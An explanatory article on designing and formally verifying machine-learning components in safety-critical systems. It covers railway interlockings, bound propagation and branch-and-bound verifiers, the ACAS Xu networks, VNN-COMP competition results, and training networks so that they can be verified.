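# Designing machine-learning systems so that their safety can be verified

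## What it means to verify a system that contains a learned component

Verification means checking that a system meets its specification. Engineers check most rigorously in safety-critical systems, such as aircraft, cars, reactors and railway signals, where a failure could injure people, destroy property or damage the environment. The usual method is to write down what each part must do, build the part to match, and then show that it does. Many newer systems contain a *learned component*, a part whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from written rules. This is usually a neural network, a mathematical function with thousands to billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training changes the parameters step by step until the function's outputs fit a set of examples. A car may rely on a neural network to find pedestrians in camera images. No engineer wrote the rule by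 which it finds them, so the usual method does not fully cover the network. How much anyone can still show about the car depends on how its designers arranged the other parts around the network.

Safety engineers distinguish verification from validation. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a committee report from the US National Academies, defines verification as establishing that engineers built the system correctly, and validation as establishing that they built the right system, one fit for its safety purpose. Suppose a smoke alarm's specification sets the density of smoke at which it must sound. An alarm that sounds at that density passes verification, but it fails validation if the people in the house would be unconscious by then. Further testing against the specification would not reveal this problem.

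Safety is a matter of degree in both cases. The National Academies committee defines risk as a function of how often harm occurs and how severe it is, and considers a system safe when its risk is below what society tolerates for that use. Society tolerates a different level of risk for an airliner than for the same aircraft in military service.

### System, environment, property

Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016), approach the subject from formal methods, the field of computer science that specifies and checks systems by mathematical proof. In their scheme a verifier takes three inputs:

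- S, a model of the system;
- E, a model of the environment, which is to say of whatever lies outside the system and can act on it;
- Φ (the Greek letter phi), the property that the system ought to have.

The verifier returns yes if S satisfies Φ in E and no otherwise. A no typically comes with a *counterexample*, an input or run of the system that violates the property, which engineers can use to trace the fault. *Sciduction* (Seshia, 2012) had already written the question as S ∥ E ⊨ Φ, where ∥ joins the system to its environment and ⊨ means "satisfies". Here, Φ is nearly always a *safety property*, a precise statement of what must never happen or must always hold.

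A yes answer covers every behaviour that S and E together allow, which is the advantage of proof over testing. *Trustworthy AI* (Wing, 2020) points out that a large system can have too many inputs, or infinitely many, to test one at a time, whereas a proof covers them all at once.

How far a "yes" can be trusted depends on the verifier. A verifier is *sound* if it never returns "yes" for a false property. It is *complete* if, given enough time, it proves or disproves every property in its class. A verifier can be sound without being complete. For example, a tool that returned "unknown" for every property would be sound but useless. A tool that ran a million simulations and returned "yes" whenever none of them failed would be unsound, because the next run might fail, though any counterexamples it found would be valid.

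Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry describe an environment model E as over-approximate if it includes everything the real environment can do and also behaviours that it cannot produce. Although such a model is inaccurate, it can still support a sound proof of safety, because a system that satisfies Φ against every behaviour in E also satisfies Φ against every real one. However, a counterexample may depend on something that could never happen, in which case engineers spend time on a spurious bug.

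### A railway interlocking, from hazard to proof

An interlocking is the control system that sets the signals on a stretch of railway and moves the points, the pieces of rail that send a train left or right at a junction. Interlockings contain no learned component, and engineers have formally verified them for years, so they are a good example of how verification works when it goes smoothly.

The process begins with hazard analysis, in which engineers list what could go wrong and what would cause it. Here the main hazards are collision and derailment. A train may derail if the points move beneath it, so signalling locks the points before a train travels over them, as *Industrial-Strength Verification of Solid State Interlocking Programs* (2021) describes.

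Engineers then assess the risk by estimating how likely each hazard is and how bad its consequences would be, and use these estimates to decide how much effort each safeguard deserves. Many industries express the result as a safety integrity level from 1 to 4. The National Academies committee suggests traffic lights at a road junction as a plausible level 1 and the electronic flight controls of an aircraft as level 4. Higher levels involve more redundancy, stricter design rules and more rigorous testing.

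Next come the safeguards and the written requirements for them. *Why does it fail?* (2026) uses an interlocking as a worked example, and its central requirement is short. A signal may show "proceed" for a route only if the interlocking has locked that route, all the points along it are in the correct position, and no other locked route overlaps it. For every route r:

proceed(r) ⇒ locked(r) ∧ pointsok(r) ∧ ¬inconflict(r)

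Engineers write this condition once, without reference to any particular station. For each station, they then supply a model of the interlocking and the track layout, which determines what "all the points along it" refers to. In the resulting verification problem, the interlocking is S, the formula is Φ, and the trains moving over the track belong to E.

The verifier is often a model checker, a program that explores the states a system can get into. *Verification of interlocking systems using statistical model checking* (2016) describes the standard procedure, in which engineers translate dangerous situations into safety properties and the model checker confirms that no reachable state of the model violates them. *Verification of railway interlocking systems* (2015) applies this to the station of Namêche in Belgium, with two simulated trains running through the network. In that study, a counterexample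 is a sequence of events that ends in a violation such as a collision. The cause may be an error in the application data, the tables that adapt a general-purpose interlocking to one site, and the faulty entry is not easy to find from the collision alone. The researchers therefore added properties that relate more directly to the tables, for example that the interlocking never locks both directions of the same stretch of track at the same time.

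The number of states can grow beyond what a model checker can explore. The 2016 work therefore simulates the scenarios likely to occur in practice, but this cannot show that a property holds in every state. *Industrial-Strength Verification of Solid State Interlocking Programs* reports automated proofs on a substantial number of live British signalling projects. Before the method could replace even part of the manual checking and testing, however, it needed a *safety case* (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use), which was still being prepared. After verification and validation, engineers still have to maintain the system, monitor it for degradation and document the whole process for whoever certifies it.

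Formal methods are also used outside railways. *Formal Verification of PLCs as a Service* (Lopez-Miguel, Fernández Adiego and colleagues, 2025) notes that IEC 61508, the general international standard for functional safety, recommends them, and describes their use on industrial controllers in a safety installation at the GSI particle accelerator in Germany. Some components were proprietary and closed to inspection, so the team had to model them from outside.

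The interlocking is tractable because each term in the formula refers to something definite. Points are set to the left or right, and a route is locked or free.

### What changes when a network goes in

Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry use an automatic emergency brake as their example. A camera films the road, a neural network detects and classifies objects, and a controller applies the brakes if the car gets too close to one. Hazard analysis and risk assessment can be done much as they are for the railway, but difficulties arise when specifying the requirements for the network.

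In *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems*, Goodloe, of NASA's Langley Research Center, explains that engineers conventionally refine requirements until they have what he calls an actionable specification, one that states precisely what output should follow from what input. A program is then correct if, whenever condition ψ holds before it runs, it finishes in a state where condition φ holds. For a network that sorts pictures of birds, the engineers have gigabytes of labelled examples, and Goodloe asks what would count as a specification of a hummingbird. The National Academies committee writes that each conventional component has a written functional specification, while a learned component has its set of training examples instead. Such a specification is always incomplete because nobody can collect an example for every combination of inputs, so engineers have to assume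 that the network interpolates sensibly between the examples.

Learned components are also harder to test. A tester needs some way of knowing the right answer for each test, and has none for a picture that no person has labelled. The usual measures of how thorough the tests are don't work as well either. Civil aviation guidelines require tests of the most critical software to cover every possible outcome of every decision in the code, but a neural network has little branching of that kind. One can instead require the tests to activate every neuron, but Goodloe considers this easy to achieve and not very meaningful.

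A network's errors also differ from those of a conventional program, whose failures come from faults that can in principle be found and removed. Training reduces a network's average error over the examples but rarely brings it to zero, and even zero error on the examples would guarantee nothing about new images. The National Academies committee notes that an error rate of 5 percent is excellent on ImageNet, a benchmark of labelled photographs, while standards for critical subsystems aim for failure rates below 10⁻⁹. The comparison is loose, because wrong labels per photograph and failures of a working subsystem are different units, and a braking system receives many images of the same pedestrian before it has to act. But the figures differ by more than seven orders of magnitude, and repeated images help less if whatever causes the error in one frame is still there in the next. The committee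 judges the gap essentially impossible to close by statistical learning alone, and concludes that the rest of the system must allow for a perception component that is often uncertain and sometimes wrong.

A colour picture of 1,000 by 600 pixels, with 256 levels for each of three colours, is one of 256 to the power of 1,800,000 possible pictures, and no one has an agreed formal description of which of them show a pedestrian. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry think it extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to formally define each type of road user. Engineers therefore lack a specification, Φ, for the network. They do have all of the network's parameters, so the system model, S, is hard mainly because of its size (the paper mentions networks of up to 60 million parameters) or because some systems keep learning after release.

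They also lack a good model of the environment, E. An interlocking has a well-defined interface with its surroundings, while a car must deal with an unknown number of other road users through sensors that are themselves hard to model. The permissive environment model that works for conventional systems is a poor fit for traffic. If other drivers may do anything at any moment, some accident is nearly always possible, and the verifier returns one spurious counterexample after another. Probabilities can narrow the model, but they are only estimates from data. Wing proposes that anyone verifying a learned model by itself replace E with a description D of the data, covering both the available data and the data the model has yet to receive. She then asks how anyone can trust a description of data that nobody has seen.

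Designers can make E smaller by restricting the system to an *operational design domain* (ODD), the set of conditions in which it is designed to operate. The National Academies committee gives the example of a highly automated car, whose ODD might consist of freeways in daytime and good weather. The ODD is a commitment by the designers, while E is a mathematical object, so a proof against E covers the ODD only if E includes everything that can happen within it. The car must also detect when it has left the ODD, and if it relies on a learned component to recognise fog, that component will make errors too.

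### How a verified system can still cause harm

A "yes" from a sound verifier is about S, E and Φ, so it applies to a real road or railway only as far as they describe it accurately. Wing observes that traditional verification has to assume that the environment and the property are correct.

If the environment model E for an interlocking contains only trains that stop at red signals, even a flawless proof doesn't cover a driver who slides past a red signal on wet rails. Seshia (2012) notes that engineers usually build E by hand and can miss bugs if they build it wrongly. His example is proving how long a program takes to run, which requires a model of the processor. Creating that model could take several months even for a relatively simple microcontroller.

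The property can be wrong even if the environment is right. An interlocking that keeps every signal at red forever satisfies the formula given above, because the formula restricts only the signals that show "proceed". No train would move, so the 2016 interlocking work formalises availability as well as safety. In a braking system, let Φ require a minimum distance to anything in front of the car. A car that brakes hard on a motorway because its network mistakes a drifting plastic bag for a child satisfies Φ, but the lorry behind may run into it. Seshia reports that, in practice, specifications are rarely complete and sometimes inconsistent, and that deciding when to stop verifying often depends on asking "have we written enough properties (and the right ones)?"

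In each of these cases, verification succeeds but validation fails. Learned components make such failures more likely because they tend to be used where E and Φ are hardest to write.

### Four things to verify

Engineers and researchers have responded by choosing different *verification targets*. A target is the thing for which they try to show that a safety claim holds.

- Researchers who build network verifiers, among them the Reluplex and Marabou tools that Goodloe surveys, take the network itself and try to prove properties such as *local robustness*, which means that its decision stays the same for all inputs within a stated distance of a given input.
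- Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, one of whose five principles is to specify end-to-end behaviour, take the whole system and an *end-to-end property* of it, such as a minimum distance, that does not mention the learned component.
- Goodloe and colleagues at NASA, who developed the Copilot framework for monitoring software in operation, work on the *runtime guard*, a component that checks or overrides the learned component while the system runs.
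- The National Academies committee takes performance in each operating scenario, such as a right turn across a pedestrian crossing, and wants engineers to confirm that the system reaches the required level in every one.

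## The case for proving properties of the network itself

To prove something about a car in traffic, an engineer needs a model of traffic, and nobody has a good one. But the engineer has every parameter of the network inside the car and knows the arithmetic that combines them. Researchers who verify the network itself use this knowledge to try to prove statements about the arithmetic that hold for every input in some region.

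Such a region can contain far more inputs than anyone could test. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 255. If each number may stay the same or rise or fall by one, a change that nobody would notice, there are about 3 to the power of 3,072 possible pictures, a number with more than 1,400 digits. A proof covers all of them, including those no tester would think to try.

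Fink, Adiego and colleagues point out in *Towards Safe and Robust Neural Network Controllers at CERN* that a small change to an input can lead to an unsafe output, and that sensor noise or a disturbance in the surroundings can cause such a change as easily as an attacker can. Testers usually search for inputs that cause unsafe outputs with projected gradient descent, which changes an input step by step in the direction that most increases the network's error and moves it back whenever it leaves the permitted region.

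A search for counterexamples can miss ones that exist. The developers of one verifier built a benchmark, SoundnessBench, in which some networks have counterexamples that gradient search tends to miss. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a deliberately simple tool that searched only by projected gradient descent found no counterexamples in the benchmark's 60 test problems, while the strongest verifier found 45. A search that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence that no counterexample exists. The developers hid these counterexamples on purpose, so the result doesn't show how often ordinary networks contain hidden ones.

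### Local robustness

The property that researchers most often try to prove is local robustness. A classifier computes a score f_j(x) for each class j and picks the class with the highest score. Let x₀ be a given input and c the class that the network picks for it. The network is locally robust at x₀, with radius ε, if

f_c(x) > f_j(x) for every class j ≠ c and every x with ‖x − x₀‖∞ ≤ ε.

Here ‖x − x₀‖∞ means the largest change in any single coordinate. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, ε = 1/255 allows every value in the picture to change by one level at the same time.

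This definition avoids the need for the missing specification. Engineers cannot write a formula for "pedestrian", but they can label a photograph and require that nearly identical photographs receive the same answer. However, each proof covers only the neighbourhood of one photograph. The formula also does not require c to be the correct class, so engineers have to compare it with the label separately. There is a separate dispute about whether robustness is the right property to prove.

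Local robustness is one instance of a more general problem, which Fink and colleagues write as x ∈ X ⇒ f(x) ∈ Y. Given a set X of inputs and a set Y of acceptable outputs, the task is to prove that the network f maps everything in X into Y. Most tools restrict X to a small region around one fixed input, but when the inputs have a physical meaning, engineers can choose X and Y to suit the application. The aerospace company Collins supplied the competition with networks that estimate the remaining useful life of an aircraft component from sensor readings. Some of the properties to be checked require the estimate to fall within an expected range whenever the readings fall within given ranges. Others require the estimate to move in only one direction when the readings shift. The set also includes robustness properties. Several tools independently proved 45 of its 62 problems and refuted the other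 17.

### Bound propagation

A typical network consists of layers. Each layer forms weighted sums of its inputs and passes every sum through a simple nonlinear function. The most common choice is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The following network has two inputs, two ReLUs and one output:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

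h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

y = h₁ + h₂

Let x₁ and x₂ each lie anywhere between −1 and 1, and suppose that safety requires y ≤ 3. Bound propagation works from the inputs to the output and computes a range for each quantity on the way:

1. The sums x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ both lie between −2 and 2.
2. ReLU cuts off the negative part, so h₁ and h₂ both lie between 0 and 2.
3. Their sum y therefore lies between 0 and 4.

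The computed upper bound of 4 is greater than 3, so it does not prove the property. The property still holds, because y never exceeds 2. h₁ equals 2 only when x₂ is 1, and h₂ equals 2 only when x₂ is −1, so they cannot both be 2. The interval calculation includes this impossible case because it treats h₁ and h₂ as independent. The method is sound, because the true range always lies inside the computed one, but it is incomplete, because it can fail to prove a property that is true.

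One remedy is to carry formulas through the network instead of bare numbers. Between z = −2 and z = 2, the graph of ReLU(z) never rises above the straight line z/2 + 1, which joins its two end points. Hence

h₁ ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1 and h₂ ≤ (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1.

Adding these cancels x₂ and leaves y ≤ x₁ + 2, so y is at most 3. This proves the property in a single pass. Verifiers in the CROWN family use linear bounds of this type, and α-CROWN also tightens the bounds by gradient ascent. Other tools describe the possible values at each layer as a geometric shape, such as a zonotope or a star set, which also preserves how the quantities depend on one another.

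### Branch and bound

If the bounds are too loose to settle a property, a verifier can divide the problem and bound each part. In the example, plain intervals are enough once the range of x₂ is split at zero. When x₂ lies between 0 and 1, the sum x₁ + x₂ is at most 2 and the difference x₁ − x₂ is at most 1, so y ≤ 3. In the other half, h₁ is at most 1 and h₂ is at most 2, so again y ≤ 3. The two halves cover every input, so the bound holds everywhere.

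Branch and bound turns this into a general procedure:

1. Compute bounds on the output for the current region.
2. If the bounds satisfy the property, close the region.
3. If not, look for a counterexample in the region. If there is one, stop, because the property is false.
4. Otherwise split the region and return to step 1 with each part.

The property is proved when no open region remains. If time runs out first, the verifier returns "unknown".

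A stricter requirement takes more splitting. Cutting the range of x₂ into n equal parts gives the bound y ≤ 2 + 2/n. Proving y ≤ 2.01 this way takes 200 parts, and no finite number of parts will prove y ≤ 2, even though that bound is true.

Splitting on the ReLUs avoids this. A ReLU is either on, in which case it passes its input through unchanged, or off, in which case its output is zero. Two ReLUs give four cases:

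| h₁ | h₂ | Output | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | y = 2x₁ | 2 |
| on | off | y = x₁ + x₂ | at most 2 |
| off | on | y = x₁ − x₂ | at most 2 |
| off | off | y = 0 | 0 |

In each case the network is a linear function, and maximizing a linear function over a region with flat sides is routine. Together, the four cases prove y ≤ 2 exactly. A verifier that can split on every ReLU and solves each remaining linear problem exactly is complete for ReLU networks, apart from rounding errors.

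Fink and colleagues find that neither bound propagation nor exact optimisation is enough on its own for deep networks or large inputs. The propagated bounds become too loose, and exact optimisation has too many combinations to search. Tools that combine the two have verified properties of networks with up to tens of thousands of ReLUs.

### Why the number of cases explodes

A ReLU is undecided in a region if its input can be either positive or negative there. Two undecided ReLUs gave four cases, and n give up to 2ⁿ, which is about 10⁹⁰ for n = 300. Real searches close most branches long before that because a small input region leaves many ReLUs always on or always off, and one good bound can rule out a huge number of cases together, but neither helps in the worst case.

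A cleverer algorithm is unlikely to remove the worst case, and one of the competition's benchmarks shows why. Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester generated random instances of 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c". He then encoded each instance as a network with one hidden layer. One way to do this is to represent true as 1 and false as 0, and to give each clause its own ReLU. For "a or b or not c", ReLU(c − a − b) equals 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. The first output is 1 minus the sum of these terms, so when every input is 0 or 1, it reaches 1 only if every clause is true. Inputs between 0 and 1 could also bring it to 1 without satisfying the clauses. To rule them out, the second output adds up ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1) over all the variables, which is zero only if every variable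 is exactly 0 or 1.

Deciding whether this network can output 1 and 0 is the same as solving the original 3-SAT problem. A verifier that was fast on every network could therefore solve every 3-SAT problem quickly. After half a century of trying, nobody has found an algorithm that can do this, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

How hard a proof is also depends on how the network represents its function. Researchers at George Mason University wrote a program, Relusplitter, that rewrites a network to have more undecided ReLUs while computing exactly the same outputs. The competition included 120 Relusplitter problems, some using original networks and others using rewritten ones. The two best tools each solved all 120, with 96 proofs and 24 counterexamples. A third tool, Bright, found all 24 counterexamples but only 58 of the proofs.

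### Reluplex and the collision-avoidance networks

In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues published Reluplex, an SMT solver. SMT solvers are programs that decide whether a set of constraints mixing logic and arithmetic has a solution. To verify a network, the user asks the solver to find an input in X whose output lies outside Y. Any such input is a counterexample, and if the solver proves that none exists, the property holds.

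Their test case, ACAS Xu, became the best known in the field. The system advises aircraft on how to turn to avoid a collision, and the researchers worked with 45 neural networks that issue its advisories. Each network is tiny by current standards, with 300 ReLU neurons in six layers and about 13,000 parameters. It has five inputs that describe the state of the aircraft and five outputs, one for each possible advisory. The system issues the advisory whose output is lowest.

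This setting suits proof because the networks have five inputs, each with a physical meaning. An engineer can therefore describe a whole class of encounters as a region and state which outputs are acceptable there, which nobody can do for photographs. Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties. In later work on Reluplex's successor, Marabou, the team checked the first four on all 45 networks, and the competition does the same. Each of the other six applies to a single network, making 186 problems in all.

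The original runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026 the competition allowed 116 seconds per problem, and three tools settled all 186. One of them, PyRAT, took less than three seconds on each of the first 45. Part of this speed comes from better hardware, and part may come from the years developers have had to tune their tools to these networks. Tuning does not explain all of it, though, since NeuralSAT, whose developers do not tune it to individual benchmarks, settled 183.

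The results are less reassuring than the speed. The tools proved 139 of the properties and refuted 47, so in about a quarter of the cases some input makes the network do what the property forbids. The tools also found counterexamples for all 50 problems in a new set which, judging by its name, concerns monotonicity in the same networks. One bad advisory does not necessarily lead to a collision, and finding out whether it would requires an analysis of the aircraft in motion.

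### The annual competition

Since 2020, researchers have compared their verification tools every year at the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP). Each problem, or instance, consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A benchmark is a set of related instances, normally with a total time limit of six hours. The organisers run all the tools themselves on rented machines of equal cost. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, earns nothing if it runs out of time, and loses 150 points for a wrong answer.

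The tools' developers propose many of the benchmarks and vote on which to use. A benchmark goes into the regular track if at least half of the participants choose it, and into an extended track otherwise. The developers therefore have a large say in what their tools are tested on. The results are a fair comparison between verifiers, but the benchmarks are not a random sample of the networks that engineers would like to verify.

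*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports how seven tools ranked on 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks, after an eighth team withdrew. α,β-CROWN, from a team led at the University of Illinois, won with 1,566.9 of a possible 1,600 points on the regular track, followed by NeuralSAT with 1,430.2 and PyRAT with 1,228.4. The winner settled 2,575 regular instances, 1,493 by proof and 1,082 by counterexample. Kaulen and colleagues observe that the best tools now use similar methods, propagating linear bounds on graphics processors inside a branch-and-bound loop.

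The 2026 competition was larger, with 13 ranked tools, 24 regular benchmarks and 6 extended ones. α,β-CROWN won again, settling 3,164 of the 3,373 regular instances, or 94 percent. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. A team at Stony Brook University produced it in two months with the AI coding assistant Claude Code. The totals do not measure progress because the benchmarks change from year to year, but the organisers plan to introduce a fixed set for that purpose.

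### Solved is not the same as proved safe

The competition counts a problem as solved if the tool finds a proof or a counterexample, since either is a correct answer. For an engineer who wants to use the network, the two could hardly be more different. Of the regular instances in 2026, α,β-CROWN proved 59 percent and refuted 35 percent. The mixture varies greatly from task to task:

| Task (α,β-CROWN, 2026) | Instances | Proved | Refuted | Open |
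|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision-avoidance advisories (ACAS Xu) | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Safety certificates for control tasks | 12 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Stability of a drone controller | 80 | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| Object detection | 72 | 66 | 0 | 6 |
| Vision transformers | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign recognition | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |

The control tasks have only two to six inputs, and the leading tool resolved every task. Some of these proofs cover much more than the neighbourhood of an example. A safety certificate is a function that, if it meets certain conditions, guarantees that a controller keeps its system within safe limits, and its benchmark requires those conditions to hold across the entire bounded state space. The drone benchmark uses a quantity somewhat like energy to show that the controller brings the drone to rest. However, its proofs use a small trained network as a simplified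 model of the drone's real dynamics.

The result on traffic signs was nearly the opposite. Mădălina Eraşcu and Andreea Postovan of the West University of Timișoara trained three networks on German road signs, the best of which classifies 96 percent of the German test images correctly. For each network they chose three test images at random and five radii from 1 to 15, presumably in brightness levels out of 255, which makes 45 instances. α,β-CROWN found a counterexample, meaning a change within the radius that makes the network misread the sign, in 36 instances and proved none robust. The competition gave it the full 100 points for these counterexamples because no other tool did better. The networks are also hard to analyse because most of their weights are restricted to +1 or −1 to save memory and energy. The other nine instances might be robust, or they might have counterexamples that the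 search missed.

The object-detection figures look much better, but a detector could satisfy the property being proved and still report objects that are not there. The network is a cut-down version of the YOLO detector that takes 52 by 52 pixel images. An instance counts as proved if, under every permitted disturbance, at least one of the network's boxes still identifies the same object with enough confidence.

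The vision transformers show how selection affects the figures. Most current language models and many image models are transformers, whose internal operations are harder to bound than ReLUs. The two in the benchmark have only two and three layers, fewer than 80,000 parameters, and an accuracy of about 60 percent on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. Before the competition, the proposers removed the images for which a strong gradient search found a counterexample and those for which a basic bound already gave a proof. Unsurprisingly, no competitor then found a counterexample for any of the remaining 200 images. α,β-CROWN proved robustness at a radius of 1/255 for 123 of them, within 100 seconds per image.

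Another tool, ACT, returned "proved" for all 200. That would be a remarkable advance if it were right, but the benchmark can't confirm it. Its proposers warn that it may fail to expose false proofs because nearly all known counterexamples were removed. ACT also gave ten incorrect results on other benchmarks, so its 200 proofs need independent checking before anyone relies on them.

A network's size alone does not determine what a verifier can prove. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 instances on VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, and none on traffic-sign networks with fewer than two million. The size of the input region that a proof covers also matters a great deal, and for images it is often very small. The MetaRoom benchmark tests slight movements of a camera inside a room, which are more realistic than arbitrary changes to pixels. The leading tools proved 93 of its 100 instances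 and refuted six, but the movements are only about a hundredth of a millimetre or a few ten-thousandths of a degree, less than a robot's camera moves in normal use.

### When verifiers are wrong

The argument for proof over testing depends on the verifier being sound, but verifiers, like other programs, have bugs. For 2026, Ladner and colleagues list 94 incorrect results from NeuralSAT, 58 from another established tool, nnenum, and one from α,β-CROWN. A newcomer, Agate, had 955, though its developer reports that a late bug spoiled the counterexamples it submitted. A faulty counterexample is less dangerous than a false proof.

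These counts are probably too low. The organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance, so they can expose a false proof only if some other tool produces a valid counterexample. If no tool finds one, the false proof earns 10 points. Benchmarks with known answers, such as the 3-SAT networks, help. Half of the formulas have a solution and half do not. On these 100 instances, CORA, a tool from the Technical University of Munich, gave one wrong answer, and the simple tool that had failed on SoundnessBench gave 14.

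Two tools can contradict each other without either losing points. On a new adaptive cruise control benchmark with 50 instances, α,β-CROWN reported 34 proofs, while PyRAT and Vibecheck each reported 17 counterexamples, so at least one instance received both a proof and a counterexample. Under the rules, a counterexample that violates the property only within a small numerical tolerance earns full points but does not overturn another tool's proof. Such borderline cases come from rounding errors in computer arithmetic.

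A more lasting solution would be for each verifier to write its proof in a form that a much simpler program can check. Engineers would then have to trust the small checker rather than the large verifier. Several groups are working on this, and the organisers hope eventually to require such proofs for entry.

### A cooling tower at CERN

Fink and colleagues describe how CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory, has begun to apply these methods to its own equipment, for example to the control of a cooling tower. The conventional approach, model predictive control, uses a model of the system to compute a nearly optimal action at each step, subject to explicit safety constraints. A neural network can learn to imitate such a controller, but the constraints do not carry over, so the network may break a limit that the original controller enforces. Verification can recover part of the guarantee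 that the system will stay within its limits.

Lopez and colleagues at CERN verified selected properties of a network of this kind, including one about the speed of the tower's fans. The engineers wanted to know whether the controller could ever use speeds in a given range, from v_min to v_max. This depends on whether some input produces such a speed, but verifiers prove that a property holds for all inputs, so the property has to be negated. X is the set of all possible inputs, and Y is the set of outputs whose fan speed lies outside the range. If the verifier proves that every output falls in Y, the controller never uses those speeds. If it finds a counterexample, that input produces a speed in the range, which is what the engineers were looking for. A refutation is therefore the good result here, and a table that listed it only as "refuted" would mislead readers who did not know how the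 engineers had phrased the question.

Fink and colleagues describe a workflow for turning an engineer's requirement into a formula. Recent standards documents on machine learning recommend this workflow, including ISO/PAS 8800 for the car industry. A safety engineer first states a requirement based on a risk analysis, a control engineer makes it concrete, and a formal-methods specialist translates it into a formula that a tool can read. They often have to repeat these steps several times because control engineers think in terms of convergence and stability, while formal-methods specialists use logic, and the two groups misunderstand each other.

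Some requirements cannot be proved from the network alone. Fink and colleagues give the example "the temperature must never go above 60°C". The network outputs control actions, and the temperature depends on how the plant responds to a sequence of these actions. A proof that the temperature stays within the limit therefore also needs a description of the plant.

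## Designing and training a network so that proofs are feasible

A verifier normally receives a finished network whose designers may not have considered verification. In *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018) proposed co-design, which treats training and verification as a single design problem. Many networks fit a set of examples about equally well, but some are far easier to verify than others, so engineers can aim for one of the easier ones from the start.

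### Inputs, size and activations

A verifier can split the input region instead of the ReLUs. This works best when there are few inputs, because cutting each input range into ten parts gives 10ⁿ boxes for n inputs. That is 100,000 boxes for an ACAS Xu collision-avoidance network, which has five inputs, and 10³⁰⁷² for a 32-by-32-pixel colour image. According to Kaulen and colleagues, the verifier PyRAT can split the inputs on small problems and splits the ReLUs on larger networks. In the later competition that Ladner and colleagues describe, the control tasks had at most six inputs, and the leading tool settled all these tasks.

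The designers of ACAS Xu's networks reduced the inputs to each network from seven to five by dividing the problem into operating regions. They fixed two variables, the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, at five and nine set values respectively, and trained a separate network for each of the 45 combinations. Each network therefore has only part of the full function to represent. But engineers must verify all 45 networks and the logic that chooses between them, and proofs for two neighbouring time values do not cover the times in between. Katz and colleagues verified only the divided version, so their timings do not show how much verification time the division saved.

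Smaller networks are usually easier to verify, though the evidence is mixed. Xiao and colleagues trained a three-layer and a six-layer network on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. With pixel values from 0 to 1 and a radius of 0.3, the larger network withstood a strong gradient search on 93.3 percent of the test images and the smaller one on 92.1 percent. But with 120 seconds per image, the verifier could prove robustness on only 59.6 percent of the images for the larger network, compared with 80.7 percent for the smaller. At a radius of 0.1, the larger network did slightly better. The networks also differed in more than size, because memory limits forced the researchers to use cruder bounds when training the larger one.

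The activation function determines whether splitting is guaranteed to finish. Splitting a ReLU gives two exactly linear pieces, but a smooth function such as the hyperbolic tangent stays curved however finely the verifier divides its range. Halving an interval shrinks the gap between the bounding lines to roughly a quarter of its size but never closes it. The verifier can still prove a property that holds by some margin, but it is not guaranteed to reach an answer eventually, as it would be with piecewise-linear functions.

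### Pruning and quantisation

Pruning removes parts of a network that contribute little. Xiao and colleagues added three forms of it to *adversarial training*, which trains a network on inputs that a gradient search has altered to cause errors. They first added a penalty on the absolute size of the weights, which pushes many of them towards zero. Then they set every weight smaller than 0.001 to zero. Finally, they replaced each ReLU that was on for fewer than 10 percent of the training images with zero, and made each ReLU that was off for fewer than 10 percent pass its input through unchanged. Each zero weight removes a term from the constraints the verifier has to solve, and each replaced ReLU removes a possible split.

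| MNIST, radius 0.1 | Test accuracy | Proved robust | Undecided ReLUs per image | Average solving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training alone | 99.17% | 19.00% | 1,518 | 2,970 s |
| + penalty on weights | 99.00% | 82.17% | 505 | 22.0 s |
| + small weights set to zero | 98.99% | 89.13% | 503 | 11.7 s |
| + ReLUs replaced | 98.94% | 91.58% | 278 | 6.4 s |
| + stability penalty | 98.68% | 94.33% | 101 | 0.5 s |

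The top row covers only 100 images, with a time limit of an hour each, because verification was so slow. The other rows cover all 10,000 test images, with a limit of 120 seconds each. Pruning lowered accuracy by less than a quarter of a percentage point and made verification practical.

Quantisation stores weights and intermediate values in a few bits each, which saves memory and energy, but it is doubtful whether it makes proofs easier. It leaves only finitely many values to consider, but rounding turns a straight line into a staircase, and each step may be another case to check. In the extreme version, neurons output only the sign of their input, +1 or −1. If a ReLU's input lies between −0.01 and 0.01, its output lies between 0 and 0.01. A sign neuron with the same input can output either −1 or +1, and its bounds stay this wide however narrow the range around zero is. The traffic-sign networks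 that Ladner and colleagues describe have mostly +1 and −1 weights, and the leading tool proved none of their 45 instances robust. However, it showed that 36 were not robust, so better bounds would have helped with nine at most.

### Training for ReLU stability

The last row of the table comes from a penalty applied directly to the undecided ReLUs. Xiao and colleagues call these unstable and all others stable. They point out that a network of 1,000 ReLUs, 100 of them unstable, is likely to be much easier to verify than a network of 200 ReLUs that are all unstable.

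During training, interval arithmetic gives a lowest value l and a highest value u for the number entering each ReLU. The training loss then includes, for each ReLU, the term

−tanh(1 + u·l).

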